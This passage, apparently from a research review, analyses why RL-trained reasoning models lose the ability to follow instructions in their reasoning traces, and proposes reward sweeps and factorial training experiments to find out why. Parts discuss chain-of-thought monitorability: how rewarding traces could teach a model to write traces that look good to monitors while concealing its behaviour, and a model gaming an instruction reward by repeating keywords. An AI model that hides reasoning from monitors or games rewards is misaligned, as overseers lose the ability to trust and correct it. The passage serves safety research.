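The training traces came from prompts without instructions about the trace, so they never discuss such instructions. After fine-tuning, the models generally talked less about their instructions. That alone could raise scores on omission, because writing a forbidden word breaks the rule even when the model is only noting that the word is forbidden.

This can't explain the gains on capitals, because a trace in ordinary type fails regardless of what it discusses. It may not explain much of the gain on omission either, because even before fine-tuning, GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models discussed their instructions far less than Qwen3.5 and Kimi models did.

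A control group could settle this with little extra work. It would train on the same prompts, including the instructions, but with unedited traces, which neither obey the instruction nor discuss it. If omission improved as much in this group, the cause would be the traces not mentioning the instruction.

#### Was the ability latent?

Nishimura-Gasparian infers that the ability was latent, and the steering vector also supports this. The inference is plausible for capitals, because these models can already write in capitals in their answers. Fine-tuning would then only need to teach the models to apply the instruction to the trace.

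But the ability could be "latent" for different reasons. RL might have suppressed an ability that the model once used in its traces, or the model might never have applied its formatting skills there. The result fits both explanations. About 91% of traces also remain non-compliant, so the argument shouldn't extend to instructions that hardly improved.

After fine-tuning, the GPT-OSS models still generally complied less at higher reasoning effort settings, which suggests that the training didn't remove whatever makes longer reasoning harder to control.

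The effect on accuracy was mixed. In one transcript, GPT-OSS-120B was instructed to put "meow" between its words. The original model considered doing so but never started. The fine-tuned model did it, but without coherent reasoning about the problem.

### ReasonIF's fine-tuning

Kwon and colleagues had earlier tried much the same repair on GPT-OSS-20B, with these results on ReasonIF:

| Training examples | Trace compliance | Accuracy |
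|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 77% |
| 238 | 27% | 73% |
| 953 | 44% | 68% |

These gains are much larger than METR's, but the model was tested on the same six kinds of instruction it was trained on. The gains measure how well it learned to follow those kinds of instruction on new questions, and are little evidence of how well it would follow others.

After 238 examples, compliance had risen from zero to 35% on capitals, 14% on disclaimers and 9% on JSON. The gain on disclaimers is only about seven items, but it counts slightly against the opening explanation. Adding a disclaimer to a training trace doesn't change its first words, so those examples didn't teach a new opening.

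Compliance with word limits fell at first and recovered to 38% only after training on the full set. The training data may be partly responsible, since only 72% of the edited traces for this instruction met their limit, compared with at least 93% compliance for every other kind of instruction.

The falling accuracy looks like the tradeoff that the selection hypothesis predicts. The first drop, of 4 points on 300 questions, could easily be noise. The full drop of 9 points is about 2.5 standard errors if we treat the two sets of responses as independent, so it is probably real.

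Kwon and colleagues attribute the 9-point drop to overfitting, because the training questions differed from the test questions. They didn't train a comparison model on unedited traces from the same questions. If such a model had also lost 9 points, then learning to follow the instructions didn't cause the drop.

### Do answer instructions transfer to the trace?

In *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to comparing instructions about the trace with instructions about the answer. They wanted to stop models from repeating private information in their traces, and suspected that the leaks came from poor instruction-following there.

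They built three nested training sets. The smallest has 1,000 examples with instructions about the trace, such as writing it as a dialogue or in the voice of Master Yoda. The next adds 1,000 with instructions about the answer, and the largest adds another 1,000 with instructions about both. They fine-tuned six Qwen3 and Phi-4 models under 18 settings each. For each model, they then picked the checkpoint that best followed instructions in its traces and the one that best followed them in its answers.

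These are averages over the six models:

| | Before fine-tuning | Best checkpoint for traces | Best checkpoint for answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace compliance on IFEval | 38% | 59% | 37% |
| Answer compliance on IFEval | 80% | 44% | 78% |
| Maths accuracy on MathIF | 38% | 21% | 39% |

The checkpoints chosen for their answers had no more control over their reasoning traces than the original models. The channel explanation predicts this result, which would count against the version of drift in which practice with answers protects the trace.

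However, these checkpoints also didn't follow answer instructions any better than the original models, so there was no improvement in the answers that could have transferred. The training sets were also nested, so every checkpoint had trained on the 1,000 trace instructions and none isolates the effect of answer instructions.

Learning to follow instructions in the trace evidently didn't carry over to the answer. The checkpoints with the best trace compliance all came from training on trace instructions only, and their answer compliance nearly halved.

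Some of that damage came from missing answers. Qwen3-8B's best checkpoint for traces gave no answer to about 122 of 332 maths problems. Puerto and colleagues reduced this to about 10 with Staged Decoding, which writes the trace with one set of LoRA weights and then swaps in another set for the answer. The model's answer compliance on IFEval also rose from 47% to 86%.

Maths accuracy recovered much less, rising from 17% to 23%, when it had been 41% before fine-tuning. The traces themselves must therefore have caused most of the loss.

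Puerto and colleagues attribute the loss partly to their small training set and partly to an inherent trade-off between reasoning and obeying, citing Fu and colleagues among others. A trade-off would support the selection explanation. But the training traces are rewritten solutions to school arithmetic problems, and the published examples are a few lines long. A model that had learned to reason that briefly would do worse on competition maths even without a trace instruction. Testing the same checkpoints on questions without trace instructions would show how much of the loss depends on obeying them.

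Short traces could also inflate the compliance scores, since they give the model fewer chances to fail. The same concern applies to the most striking result. On a test that forbids the model to repeat a password or the secret it protects, the share of secrets that Qwen3-14B kept out of its traces rose from 12% to 89%, although the training data contained no instructions about privacy.

This looks like transfer to suppression instructions, but some of this gain, too, could come from the model writing less about the instruction. In the published example, the original model leaks the password while writing a reminder not to reveal it, whereas the fine-tuned model writes only that the user hasn't supplied the password.

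### Instruction data during RL

All these studies repair models that had already been trained. The best evidence on using instruction data during RL comes from Xiong and colleagues, who used planted hints to measure monitorability.

Their instruction-following data comes from *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which combines ordinary prompts with constraints that a program can check. RL then rewards the model for satisfying the constraints. The answer-instruction mixture is similar, but it trains the model to imitate compliant examples instead.

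Xiong and colleagues included two comparisons that bear on the mixing and timing questions. They ran RL on maths, code and science with and without instruction data. They also ran it without instruction data for 600 steps, followed by 600 steps on instruction data alone. These are the highest monitorability scores in each run:

| Training data | Qwen3-4B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, code and science | 0.54 | 0.42 |
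| The same, with instruction data mixed in | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| The same, then instruction data alone | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Instruction data alone | 0.60 | 0.39 |

Instruction data seems to help, and adding it afterwards worked at least as well as mixing it in. The timing comparison is uneven, though, because the two-stage run lasted 1,200 steps and the mixed run 800. If the mixed run sampled prompts in proportion to dataset size, it trained on instruction data for the equivalent of about 215 steps, compared with 600 in the two-stage run.

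These monitorability scores also don't measure control over the trace, because a trace can reveal the influence of a hint without following any formatting instruction. Across the models that Van Deventer and colleagues tested, control over additions and style mostly correlated positively with monitorability, while suppression sometimes correlated negatively. Monitorability can therefore rise while some kinds of control fall.

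An effect on control is plausible because checkpoints with higher monitorability tended to attend more to the prompt while writing the trace, much as GPT-OSS-20B did with the steering vector. Running ReasonIF on the saved checkpoints would show whether control rose as well. This would cover most of the timing comparison without new training, but it would still lack a run with instructions about the trace.

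### Why successful repair doesn't identify the cause

If training on 240 compliant traces gives a model control over its reasoning text after RL, that result does little to distinguish between the explanations for the missing control, because the training would probably work under all of them. Under drift, it repaired damaged weights. Under selection, it reversed a learned preference. Under the channel explanation, it taught the model that instructions also apply to its trace. If the model never had control, the training taught it a new ability.

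The speed of recovery is more informative, because a model that has kept most of an ability should regain it faster than a model that never had it would learn it. METR's study did not include a model that never had the ability for comparison.

A suitable comparison is hard to find. A separate model trained without trace instructions may learn everything faster or slower than the model under test. It may also have picked up some control from pretraining.

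A cleaner experiment would use invented instructions within a single model. The experimenter makes up 20 code words, each standing for a format, such as a particular symbol after every sentence. Before RL, the model learns to follow 10 of them, chosen at random, in its traces. After RL, separate copies of the model each learn one of the 20. Let $N_{\text{old}}$ be the average number of examples needed to reach 50% compliance with a code word taught before RL, and $N_{\text{new}}$ the number for one it has never seen. The share of training saved is

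$$S = 1 - \frac{N_{\text{old}}}{N_{\text{new}}}$$

If the old code words take 60 examples and the new ones 240, $S$ is 0.75, and the model has kept much of what it learned. If both take 240, $S$ is zero, and as far as this test can detect, RL has erased the earlier training.

$S$ could also be negative. If some RL prompts contain the old code words and complying with them lowers accuracy, selection will have trained the model to ignore them. The model may then need more examples for an old code word than for one it has never seen. Drift gives no reason to expect a negative $S$. A fixed opening would slow both kinds of code word about equally, so it shouldn't make $S$ negative by itself.

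This measures whether the model remembers which format each code word stands for, since it could probably write most of the formats anyway. That is the right measure if control depends on connecting an instruction to the trace. To test whether the model can write a difficult format, the experimenter would have to choose formats that it can't produce at first, even in its answers.

The experimenter also needs to save checkpoints every 10 or 20 examples. Nishimura-Gasparian saved the first checkpoint after 240 examples, when a model that learned quickly might already look the same as one that learned slowly. The extra runs would take little compute, since Puerto and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 1,000 examples in 3 to 28 minutes on one GPU.

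## What happens when the trace's format is itself rewarded?

Outcome-only RL ignores how a trace is worded. An experimenter can find out how much this matters by adding wording to the reward:

$$R = r(x,a) + \lambda\,c(x,z)$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a correct answer, $c$ is 1 if the trace follows the instruction in the prompt, and $\lambda$ is the weight on compliance. Several RL runs start from the same checkpoint and differ only in $\lambda$, which could be 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Some types of instruction, such as writing in capitals or numbering sentences, earn the extra reward in training, while others are held out for the test. Nobody appears to have published this sweep, although one group has done something close to one of its runs.

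### Accuracy against compliance

The main result would be a plot of accuracy against trace control, with one point for each $\lambda$. Drift predicts that control rises while accuracy stays about the same. Selection predicts that accuracy falls as control rises. The channel explanation predicts nothing in particular about accuracy, but it does predict that control will also rise for the held-out types, because the model has learned that instructions apply to its trace.

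Selection also predicts a threshold. With the extra reward, the push on the log-odds of complying becomes

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial s} = p(1-p)(q_c - q_n + \lambda)$$

where $p$ is the chance of complying, and $q_c$ and $q_n$ are the chances of a correct answer with and without compliance. If complying lowers accuracy from 80% to 70%, RL still pushes the model away from compliance at $\lambda = 0.05$ and only starts to favour it above 0.1. The break-even value of $\lambda$ is therefore an estimate of the accuracy cost. Under drift there is no cost, so even a small $\lambda$ should help, unless damage from other prompts outpaces it.

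Standard GRPO would make this threshold harder to locate. When every attempt at a question is correct, the rewards differ only by $\lambda$, and GRPO cancels $\lambda$ when it divides by the rewards' standard deviation. A $\lambda$ of 0.01 then produces the same update as a $\lambda$ of 1. The sweep should use a version of GRPO without that division.

The experimenter should measure accuracy with a trace instruction in the prompt, to see how much the model loses by complying, and without one, to see whether training damaged the model in general. The loss from complying may shrink with practice, as it did when Garcia and colleagues trained a model to reason in other European languages. A small loss at the end of training is therefore compatible with selection, and the loss at the start is a better test of it.

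Some requirements on the trace may raise accuracy. In *TRACE* (2026), adding a reward for the structure of the argument produced larger gains on school arithmetic and science questions than rewarding accuracy and length alone. The sweep should therefore include instructions that are expected to affect accuracy differently, with the results for each plotted separately.

Another problem is that a wrong answer with a compliant trace still earns $\lambda$. On questions it can't solve, the model could learn to write two compliant lines and guess. Rewarding compliance only when the answer is correct prevents this, but it moves the break-even point to $q_n/q_c - 1$, or about 0.14 in the example.

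### When no attempt complies

A run with the extra reward can fail even if the model is able to learn the format. If no attempt in a GRPO group complies, the compliance term is zero for all of them, so the update is the same as in outcome-only RL.

If each attempt complies with probability $p$, a group of $n$ contains at least one compliant attempt with probability $1-(1-p)^n$:

| Share of traces that comply | Groups of 16 with a compliant attempt | Groups of 64 with a compliant attempt |
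|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% |

Groups of 16 are common. DeepSeek used them for DeepSeek-R1, and Peng and colleagues used them in VerIF.

Even these figures are optimistic, because training can make a compliant attempt less likely if its answer is wrong. If half of a group's attempts are correct and the only compliant one is wrong, its reward at $\lambda = 0.2$ is 0.2, while the group's mean is about 0.51, so the update makes that attempt less likely. If 1% of attempts comply and half of those are correct, only about 8% of groups contain an attempt that is both compliant and correct.

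Van Deventer and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B avoids its stock openings only 0.16% of the time. At that rate, at most about 2.5% of groups of 16 traces would contain one written entirely in capitals.

Before training, the experimenter can check whether RL has anything to reinforce by sampling many traces per prompt and counting the prompts with at least one success. Peng and colleagues did this for instructions about the response. Their two starting models succeeded at least once on a larger share of IFEval prompts when given 64 attempts instead of one, an increase of more than 20 percentage points.

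#### A brief supervised start

The simplest remedy is to fine-tune the checkpoint briefly on compliant traces and start every run, including the one with $\lambda = 0$, from the fine-tuned checkpoint. With 238 examples, Kwon and colleagues reached compliance rates of 35% for capitals and 9% for JSON. At those rates, nearly every group of 16 attempts would contain at least one compliant attempt for capitals, and about 78% of groups would for JSON.

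The supervised fine-tuning before RL should be short enough to leave room for improvement, and its examples should exclude the held-out types. Its effects can still spread to those types, so the experimenter should score them again just before RL. Otherwise, the experimenter might credit the reward with a gain that came from fine-tuning.

Another option is to give partial credit for the fraction of letters in capitals, which would distinguish between attempts that all fail the strict rule. But ordinary traces differ on this measure mostly because some contain more acronyms and variable names, so RL might begin by rewarding those.

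The experimenter could also force some attempts to comply. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) introduces Ctrl-R, which enforces chosen wording patterns while the model samples its attempts, without changing the task reward. Applying Ctrl-R to a random half of each group at $\lambda = 0$ would test selection directly.

### An existing run with a compliance reward

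*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen et al., 2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-32B with a binary reward for following ReasonIF's six types of trace instruction. If that reward ignored correctness, as the paper's description suggests, the run corresponds to a very large $\lambda$.

GRPO was their baseline. In their own method, an editor finds the first place where a trace breaks the instruction, replaces it with a few compliant tokens and lets the model continue from there. The editor repeats this until the trace complies. The model then trains on the replacement tokens, which average fewer than two per edit, with a penalty that keeps the rest of the trace close to the original model's. In one version the edits stay fixed, and in the other the editor makes new ones as the model improves.

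The ± figures are standard deviations across three training runs:

| | Before training | Compliance reward | Fixed edits | New edits during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six trained types | 13% | 64% ± 6 | 87% ± 1 | 97% ± 1 |
| Capitals | 0% | 38% ± 29 | 70% ± 2 | 96% ± 1 |
| JSON | 0% | 0% ± 0 | 75% ± 1 | 95% ± 1 |
| Three held-out types | 2% | 30% ± 10 | 68% ± 0.4 | 34% ± 9 |
| Answer accuracy without a trace instruction | 96% | 91% ± 2 | 95% ± 1 | 95% ± 1 |

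The JSON row is a good example of missing signal. RL left compliance at zero in all three runs, but the same model reached 95% when it trained on edits. The model could learn the format, so RL presumably failed because it found no compliant traces to reinforce. The capitals row seems to show a similar problem. Its three runs ended far apart, as they would if success depended on whether a run happened to sample traces in capitals early on.

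These results don't test selection. Yakovleva and colleagues measured accuracy with the trace instruction removed, so the drop from 96% to 91% is a side effect of training rather than a result of following the instruction. The drop may not reflect weaker reasoning, because accuracy on 400 olympiad-level problems fell only from 61% to 60%.

The channel explanation predicts the gain on held-out instruction types. These instructions asked the model to put a draft answer between tags, divide its reasoning into labelled sections, or compare two approaches. Compliance rose from 2% to 30%, although the model had never earned a reward for following any of them.

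But the results from the two versions of edit training are hard to explain if the model learned a single rule that instructions apply to the trace. Compared with fixed edits, new edits produced more compliance on the trained types but only half as much on the held-out ones. Yakovleva and colleagues suggest that the new edits concentrated on the remaining errors within the six trained types. If so, how far control spreads beyond those types depends on which mistakes the training corrects.

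Training on capitals or Chinese makes "Okay" a less likely first word, and this less rigid opening could also explain some of the spread to held-out instructions. Comparing first-token probabilities before and after training, on prompts with these instructions, would show whether the opening became less rigid. All three held-out types asked the model to add or organise something, so it is unknown whether control also spreads to instructions to leave something out.

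### DeepSeek-R1 as an accidental experiment

DeepSeek has already rewarded one property of the trace in a widely used model. An earlier model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same trace. To prevent this in DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a language-consistency reward, described in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025):

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words of the trace in the target language}}{\text{all words of the trace}}$$

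They added it directly to the rest of the reward in both RL stages, which is roughly equivalent to $\lambda = 1$. It rarely stops providing a training signal because it gives partial credit, so a trace that is 90% English scores higher than one that is 80% English.

In ReasonIF, DeepSeek-R1 followed the language instruction every time and never followed the JSON or capitals instruction. It is tempting to conclude that RL preserved the one kind of control that DeepSeek paid for, but there are several other possible reasons for this pattern:

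- Language is easier for every model tested, and all six scored zero on JSON and capitals. DeepSeek-R1's zeros therefore can't be attributed to its rewards, and only its perfect language score stands out.
- The reward may not have depended on an instruction. The target language was presumably the language of the prompt, whereas ReasonIF asks in English for reasoning in, say, Arabic. If so, DeepSeek rewarded a habit, and the lack of spread to other instructions says little about the channel explanation.
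- SFT between the two RL stages also shaped the traces. DeepSeek collected about 600,000 reasoning examples and filtered out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. ReasonIF's JSON instruction invites the model to use code-block markers, so this filter may have trained against compliance.
- DeepSeek also rewarded other properties of the trace. Its harmlessness reward covered the trace as well as the answer, although its helpfulness reward covered only the final summary.

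A smaller experiment in *DeepSeek-R1* avoids most of these problems. DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with RL, once with the language reward and once without it. Language consistency stayed stable with the reward but gradually deteriorated without it. The model trained with the reward performed comparably on maths and slightly worse on coding.

This is good evidence that a property of the trace can decay during RL when nothing in the reward maintains it, as the drift explanation proposes. The maths result is also evidence against selection as the cause of language mixing. If mixing languages had helped the model solve maths problems, preventing it should have lowered accuracy. The coding result means selection may still play some part in coding.

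However, a model can write every trace in consistent English and still ignore a request for Spanish, so language consistency doesn't show that the model can control its trace. Repeating the experiment with ReasonIF as the test could measure that control. If the copy trained with the language reward kept more control over the language of its trace than the copy trained without it, but no more control over commas or disclaimers, the reward would have protected control only over the feature it rewarded.

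### Do rewards for the answer reach the trace?

Developers already reward models for following instructions in their responses, so it would be convenient if this also improved control over the trace. Two published methods are natural candidates for testing this. IF-RLVR, from *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, rewards responses that satisfy instructions a program can check. VerIF, from Peng and colleagues, checks length, format and keywords with code, and uses a second reasoning model to judge properties such as style.

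Both methods work well at making responses follow instructions. VerIF raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's strict IFEval score from 59.9% to 75.6%. But nobody measured whether the trace also followed instructions better. For VerIF, Peng and colleagues removed the thinking tokens before scoring. The IF-RLVR experiments included base models trained to reason between thinking markers, but the published scores don't measure whether that reasoning followed the instructions.

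Peng and colleagues have released their models, so anyone could run ReasonIF on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B before and after VerIF training. The channel explanation predicts that trace control would stay about the same despite the gain of nearly 16 points in responses. If the same weights support compliance in the trace and the answer, control should rise in both. Anyone running the test should report results for instructions to omit a word separately, since a model that has practised checking constraints may discuss them more in its trace and so repeat the forbidden word.

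IF-RLVR's results also suggest rotating the held-out instruction types in the $\lambda$ sweep. IF-RLVR left out one category of instruction at a time and found that excluding length or keyword instructions hurt IFEval scores most, while excluding letter case or format instructions hardly mattered. It also found that training on a greater variety of instructions improved generalisation. If trace control doesn't spread after training on one type, the experimenter should try several before rejecting the channel explanation.

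The second is to watch for models that follow the instruction but neglect the task. When asked to work out a flower shop's best price and include certain keywords, one IF-RLVR model only repeated the keywords. IF-RLVR raised an 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2 but lowered its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general response quality, from 33.5 to 21.3. With an added reward for overall quality, the scores were 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and 86.1 on IFEval.

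### Could the reward make traces less informative?

A serious objection to this experiment is that rewarding traces can make them less useful to monitors. If training penalises traces that look bad, the model may learn to write traces that look good while behaving as before. DeepSeek-R1's harmlessness reward illustrates the risk, since a trace that openly considers something harmful could lose reward even when the answer is harmless.

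The experimenter can reduce this risk by rewarding only surface format, such as capitals, commas or numbered sentences. A checker for capitals gives the same score to a trace that admits to cheating and one that conceals it. Compliance with instructions to omit a word should not be rewarded, because those instructions come closest to training concealment. They are still useful as a held-out test, since a rise in compliance with them would suggest that training on harmless formats also teaches models to withhold information.

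Restricting the reward leaves part of the objection in place, because a successful experiment still produces a model with more control over its trace. Yong and colleagues warn in their paper's title that controllable traces can reveal less even when nobody has trained the model to evade. The runs should therefore use small research models that nobody plans to deploy.

The experimenter should also measure informativeness at every value of $\lambda$, and could use the planted-hint test from Xiong and colleagues. The main comparison should use prompts without trace instructions, because the model that judges the traces may read capitals or JSON less accurately. If the score on these ordinary traces falls as $\lambda$ rises, the format reward has made them less informative, even though the reward never depended on their content.

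## How can the tests be combined so that the explanations come apart?

Most tests can rule out one or two explanations, but several explanations usually predict the same result. This table shows each test's predicted result if a given explanation accounted for most of the loss of trace control.

| | Checkpoint sweep | Length matching | Relabelling | Opening intervention | KL sweep | Instruction data | Format reward |
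|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Slow fall in RL, following KL | Loss remains | Little recovery | Recovery only if RL merely fixed the opening | Larger β preserves control | Answer and trace data both help | Control returns at no cost in accuracy |
| Selection | Fall in RL as accuracy rises | Loss remains | Little recovery | Recovery, with lower accuracy | Larger β preserves control | Only trace data helps, and accuracy drops | Control returns once λ exceeds the accuracy cost |
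| Length | Fall as traces lengthen | Loss disappears | Little recovery at equal length | Little recovery | Helps only if traces stay short | Helps only if traces get shorter | Control returns, mostly through shorter traces |
| Channel | Drop at SFT | Loss remains | Large recovery in answer text | Little recovery | Little effect | Only trace data helps | Control spreads to unrewarded instructions |
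| Opening | Fall as first words become uniform | Loss remains | Recovery if the answer opens differently | Large recovery, except for omitting words | Penalty on the first tokens is enough | Helps if openings become more varied | Control returns as openings vary |
| Early loss | Low before RL starts | Low control before RL, even at equal length | No particular prediction | Little recovery if the model never learned | Little effect | Slow gain, as for a new skill | No gain without a supervised start |

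### Pairs that need two tests

A KL sweep can't separate drift from selection, because a larger β should preserve control under both explanations. Adding the format reward separates them if compliance turns out not to lower accuracy, because selection would then be very unlikely. If compliance does lower accuracy, a run with random rewards, matched to the ordinary run by KL, could distinguish them.

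The channel and opening explanations are also hard to separate, because under either one, relabelling the text or banning "Okay" could restore compliance. They can be separated by running the ban alongside the version of relabelling that starts both texts with the same words. If the ban restores compliance but the label makes no difference, the opening is the cause.

The early-loss and channel explanations both predict that a checkpoint sweep will show low control after SFT. Relabelling the SFT checkpoint's reasoning shows whether the model follows instructions in answer text but not in the trace. If it does, the channel explanation may also account for the early loss, so both explanations can be right.

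### Cheapest tests first

Four tests need only released models: the opening intervention, relabelling, length matching in a fixed window, and the checkpoint sweep. They should come first, partly because they can make the expensive tests unnecessary. For example, if Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint already ignores trace instructions, RL runs that start from it can't show that RL removes control.

The next test is short fine-tuning, which shows how quickly control returns. It can also give a checkpoint enough control to make a later decline measurable.

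RL runs need the most compute, though small ones are feasible. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained adapters on a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model with RL for about 78 GPU-hours per run. At that rate, 24 runs would take about 1,900 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 113,000 for the extra training that produced Olmo 3.1 Think. But they capped each attempt at 1,536 tokens, and longer traces would take several times more compute.

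### A study with 24 training runs

Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model would suit a combined study, starting from the preference-tuned checkpoint. If that checkpoint follows too few instructions about its reasoning text, a short stage of supervised fine-tuning before RL can raise its control. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) took this approach with another behaviour. They taught small models to admit failed answers through supervised fine-tuning, then ran outcome-only RL that didn't directly reward those admissions.

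Each run would train on maths problems with a reward for correct answers, and three settings would vary:

- The length limit is either 4,000 or 16,000 tokens.
- The KL coefficient β is either zero or a value that halved the KL in a pilot run.
- After each RL update, the model takes a supervised step on traces that follow an instruction or on ordinary traces.

This gives eight combinations, or 24 runs with three random seeds for each combination. In every run, a fifth of the maths prompts should contain trace instructions, with no reward for obeying them, so that selection can act directly. The test should use kinds of instruction that don't appear in the supervised data.

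The comparison should be made at equal accuracy, and establishing that accuracy is equal requires a large set of problems. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* found that changing only the random seed used in testing could move a model's score on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 by up to 15 points.

#### Reading the results

Suppose that control starts at 40% and that the runs end with these invented averages:

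| Added to the run | Trace control after RL |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| Length limit | 16% |
| KL penalty | 20% |
| Trace data | 28% |
| Length limit and KL penalty | 22% |
| Length limit and trace data | 34% |
| KL penalty and trace data | 32% |
| All three | 34% |

Here "length limit" means the 4,000-token limit. Its main effect is the average control in the four combinations that include it, minus the average in the four that don't. That comes to 26.5 − 22.5, or 4 points. Dividing each main effect by the 30 points lost without any intervention gives its share of the loss:

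| | Gain on its own | Main effect | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length limit | 6 points | 4 points | 13% |
| KL penalty | 10 points | 5 points | 17% |
| Trace data | 18 points | 15 points | 50% |
| Not recovered | – | 6 points | 20% |

The gains from each intervention on its own add up to 34 points, which is more than RL took away, because the interventions partly protect the same thing. The main effects add up to 24 points, the same as the gain from using all three interventions together. The match is exact here because the invented numbers contain no three-way interaction.

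An interaction is a change in one intervention's effect when another is present. In this example, the length limit adds 6 points without the KL penalty and only 2 with it, possibly because the penalty already keeps traces short. The experimenter can check this from the recorded lengths. Trace data adds 18 points without the penalty and 12 with it. The length limit and trace data don't interact when effects are measured in percentage points. When effects are measured in odds, the two separate effects would combine to give 40% rather than the observed 34%, so the same results would count as an overlap. The researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the data.

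These shares measure how much each intervention protects control, which isn't quite the same as measuring what caused the loss. Trace data should help under almost any explanation, so its 50% share doesn't show which explanation is right. The length limit and KL penalty are more informative about the cause, if the logs show that they changed length and KL as intended.

#### Why run all eight combinations?

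Testing a change alone can give the wrong idea of its effect in combination with others. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five changes to a small language model in 16 combinations, with two seeds each. One change, an extra gate in the attention layers, reduced prediction error by 0.019 when added alone to the plain model. Averaged over the combinations, however, it had almost no effect on the error (an increase of 0.0018). Most of the larger gains did combine well.

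The parts of an RL recipe can interact in the same way. *JustRL* (2025) added an overlong-response penalty that had worked in another recipe, and the model's score levelled off at 50% instead of 55%. So a length limit could harm learning in one version of the proposed study and help in another.

Running only half of the combinations would save 12 runs but make some effects indistinguishable. Suppose the study kept only the three single interventions and the combination of all three. The length limit's apparent effect would then be (16 + 34)/2 − (20 + 28)/2, or 1 point instead of 4, because this comparison mixes the limit's effect with the interaction between the KL penalty and trace data. As Sengupta points out, repeating the same combinations with more seeds can't separate the two.

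### How many items and how many runs?

To distinguish compliance rates of $p_1 = 10\%$ and $p_2 = 5\%$ with 80% power at the 5% level, the number of test items needed per model is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 435$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates. The same formula gives about 250 items for a rise from 2.9% to 8.8%, the average gain that Nishimura-Gasparian measured on 900 items.

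These figures are enough to tell two saved models apart, but not to show that a KL penalty caused the difference, because two runs with identical settings can also produce different models. For a claim about training, the sample size is the number of training runs. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) accordingly treats checkpoints from one run as repeated measurements of that run. Sixteen checkpoints from Olmo 3's RL stage therefore count as a sample of one run, although they show that run in detail.

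More test items can't make up for too few runs. If σ is the standard deviation between runs, and each of $m$ runs is tested on $n$ items, the standard error of their average compliance is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{m} + \frac{p(1-p)}{mn}}$$

If σ is 3 points and compliance is 10%, one run tested on 435 items has a standard error of 3.3 points. Testing it on ten times as many items would reduce the standard error only to 3.0 points.

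In the 24-run study, each main effect compares 12 runs with 12 others. With 80% power, the study could detect effects of about these sizes:

| Standard deviation between runs, including test noise | Main effect | Change in an effect when another intervention is present |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.2 points | 2.4 points |
| 3 points | 3.7 points | 7.3 points |
| 17 points | 21 points | 41 points |

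#### Are three seeds enough?

Three seeds may be enough to measure accuracy. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated RL runs on coding problems with three seeds and found standard deviations of about 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7-billion-parameter models and under 0.5 for 32-billion-parameter ones.

But RL rewards that behaviour, and behaviour it doesn't reward can vary much more between runs. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B 20 times with the same outcome-only procedure, changing only the seed. The models solved between 34% and 49% of the problems, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. This range suggests a standard deviation of around 17 points. If trace control varied that much, 24 runs could detect only an effect of at least 20 points, two-thirds of the invented 30-point loss.

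On average, the models admitted 63% of their failures after RL, compared with 68% before. Ten runs ended above the starting model and ten below. A single run could have suggested a large gain or a large loss, even though the average hardly changed. Trace control might drift in the same way, rising in some runs and falling in others instead of declining in all of them.

Using the same seed in every arm wouldn't solve the problem. Feng and colleagues kept the seed fixed and changed only how the computer divided each batch, and the resulting rounding differences moved the admission rate between 19% and 85%.

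Trace control may be more stable, because it depends on an explicit instruction. Feng and colleagues taught models to write "Thanks for the question" without specifying when, and its frequency after RL ranged from 0% to 90%. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use the phrase, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end of RL. This is modest evidence that outcome-only RL does not inevitably erode unrewarded instruction-following. However, the runs lasted only 300 steps, and the rule was much simpler than writing a whole trace in capitals.

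A pilot should therefore measure the variation between runs before anyone commits to three seeds, and it needs more than three runs to do so. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found a standard deviation of 4.4 points in accuracy across three SFT runs, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Ten runs without any intervention would narrow the interval to roughly 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. The full study could pool the variation within each of the eight combinations into one estimate, but only if the variation is about the same in each. A KL penalty may make it unequal, since Feng and colleagues found that penalising departures from the starting model on failed attempts made the admission rate much more consistent between runs.

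*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to RL training, says a single seed is enough for measurements such as processing speed, but not for showing a 2-point gain in accuracy. Claims about trace control also need results from more than one seed.

### Updating on a result

Suppose a researcher starts with four explanations (length, drift, selection and opening) and gives each a 25% chance of being the main cause. A large gap in control between the checkpoints before and after RL survives length matching. In this invented example, that result has a probability of 0.1 under length and 0.6 under each of the others. Bayes' rule gives

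$$P(\text{length}\mid\text{gap remains}) = \frac{0.25\times 0.1}{0.25\times 0.1 + 3\times 0.25\times 0.6} \approx 0.05$$

Length falls to about 5%, and the others rise to about 32% each. The result doesn't help to choose among those three.

If the gap had disappeared instead, the probability of the length explanation would have risen only to 43%. That result had a probability of 0.4 under the other explanations, so it would have been much weaker evidence for the length explanation than the remaining gap was against it.

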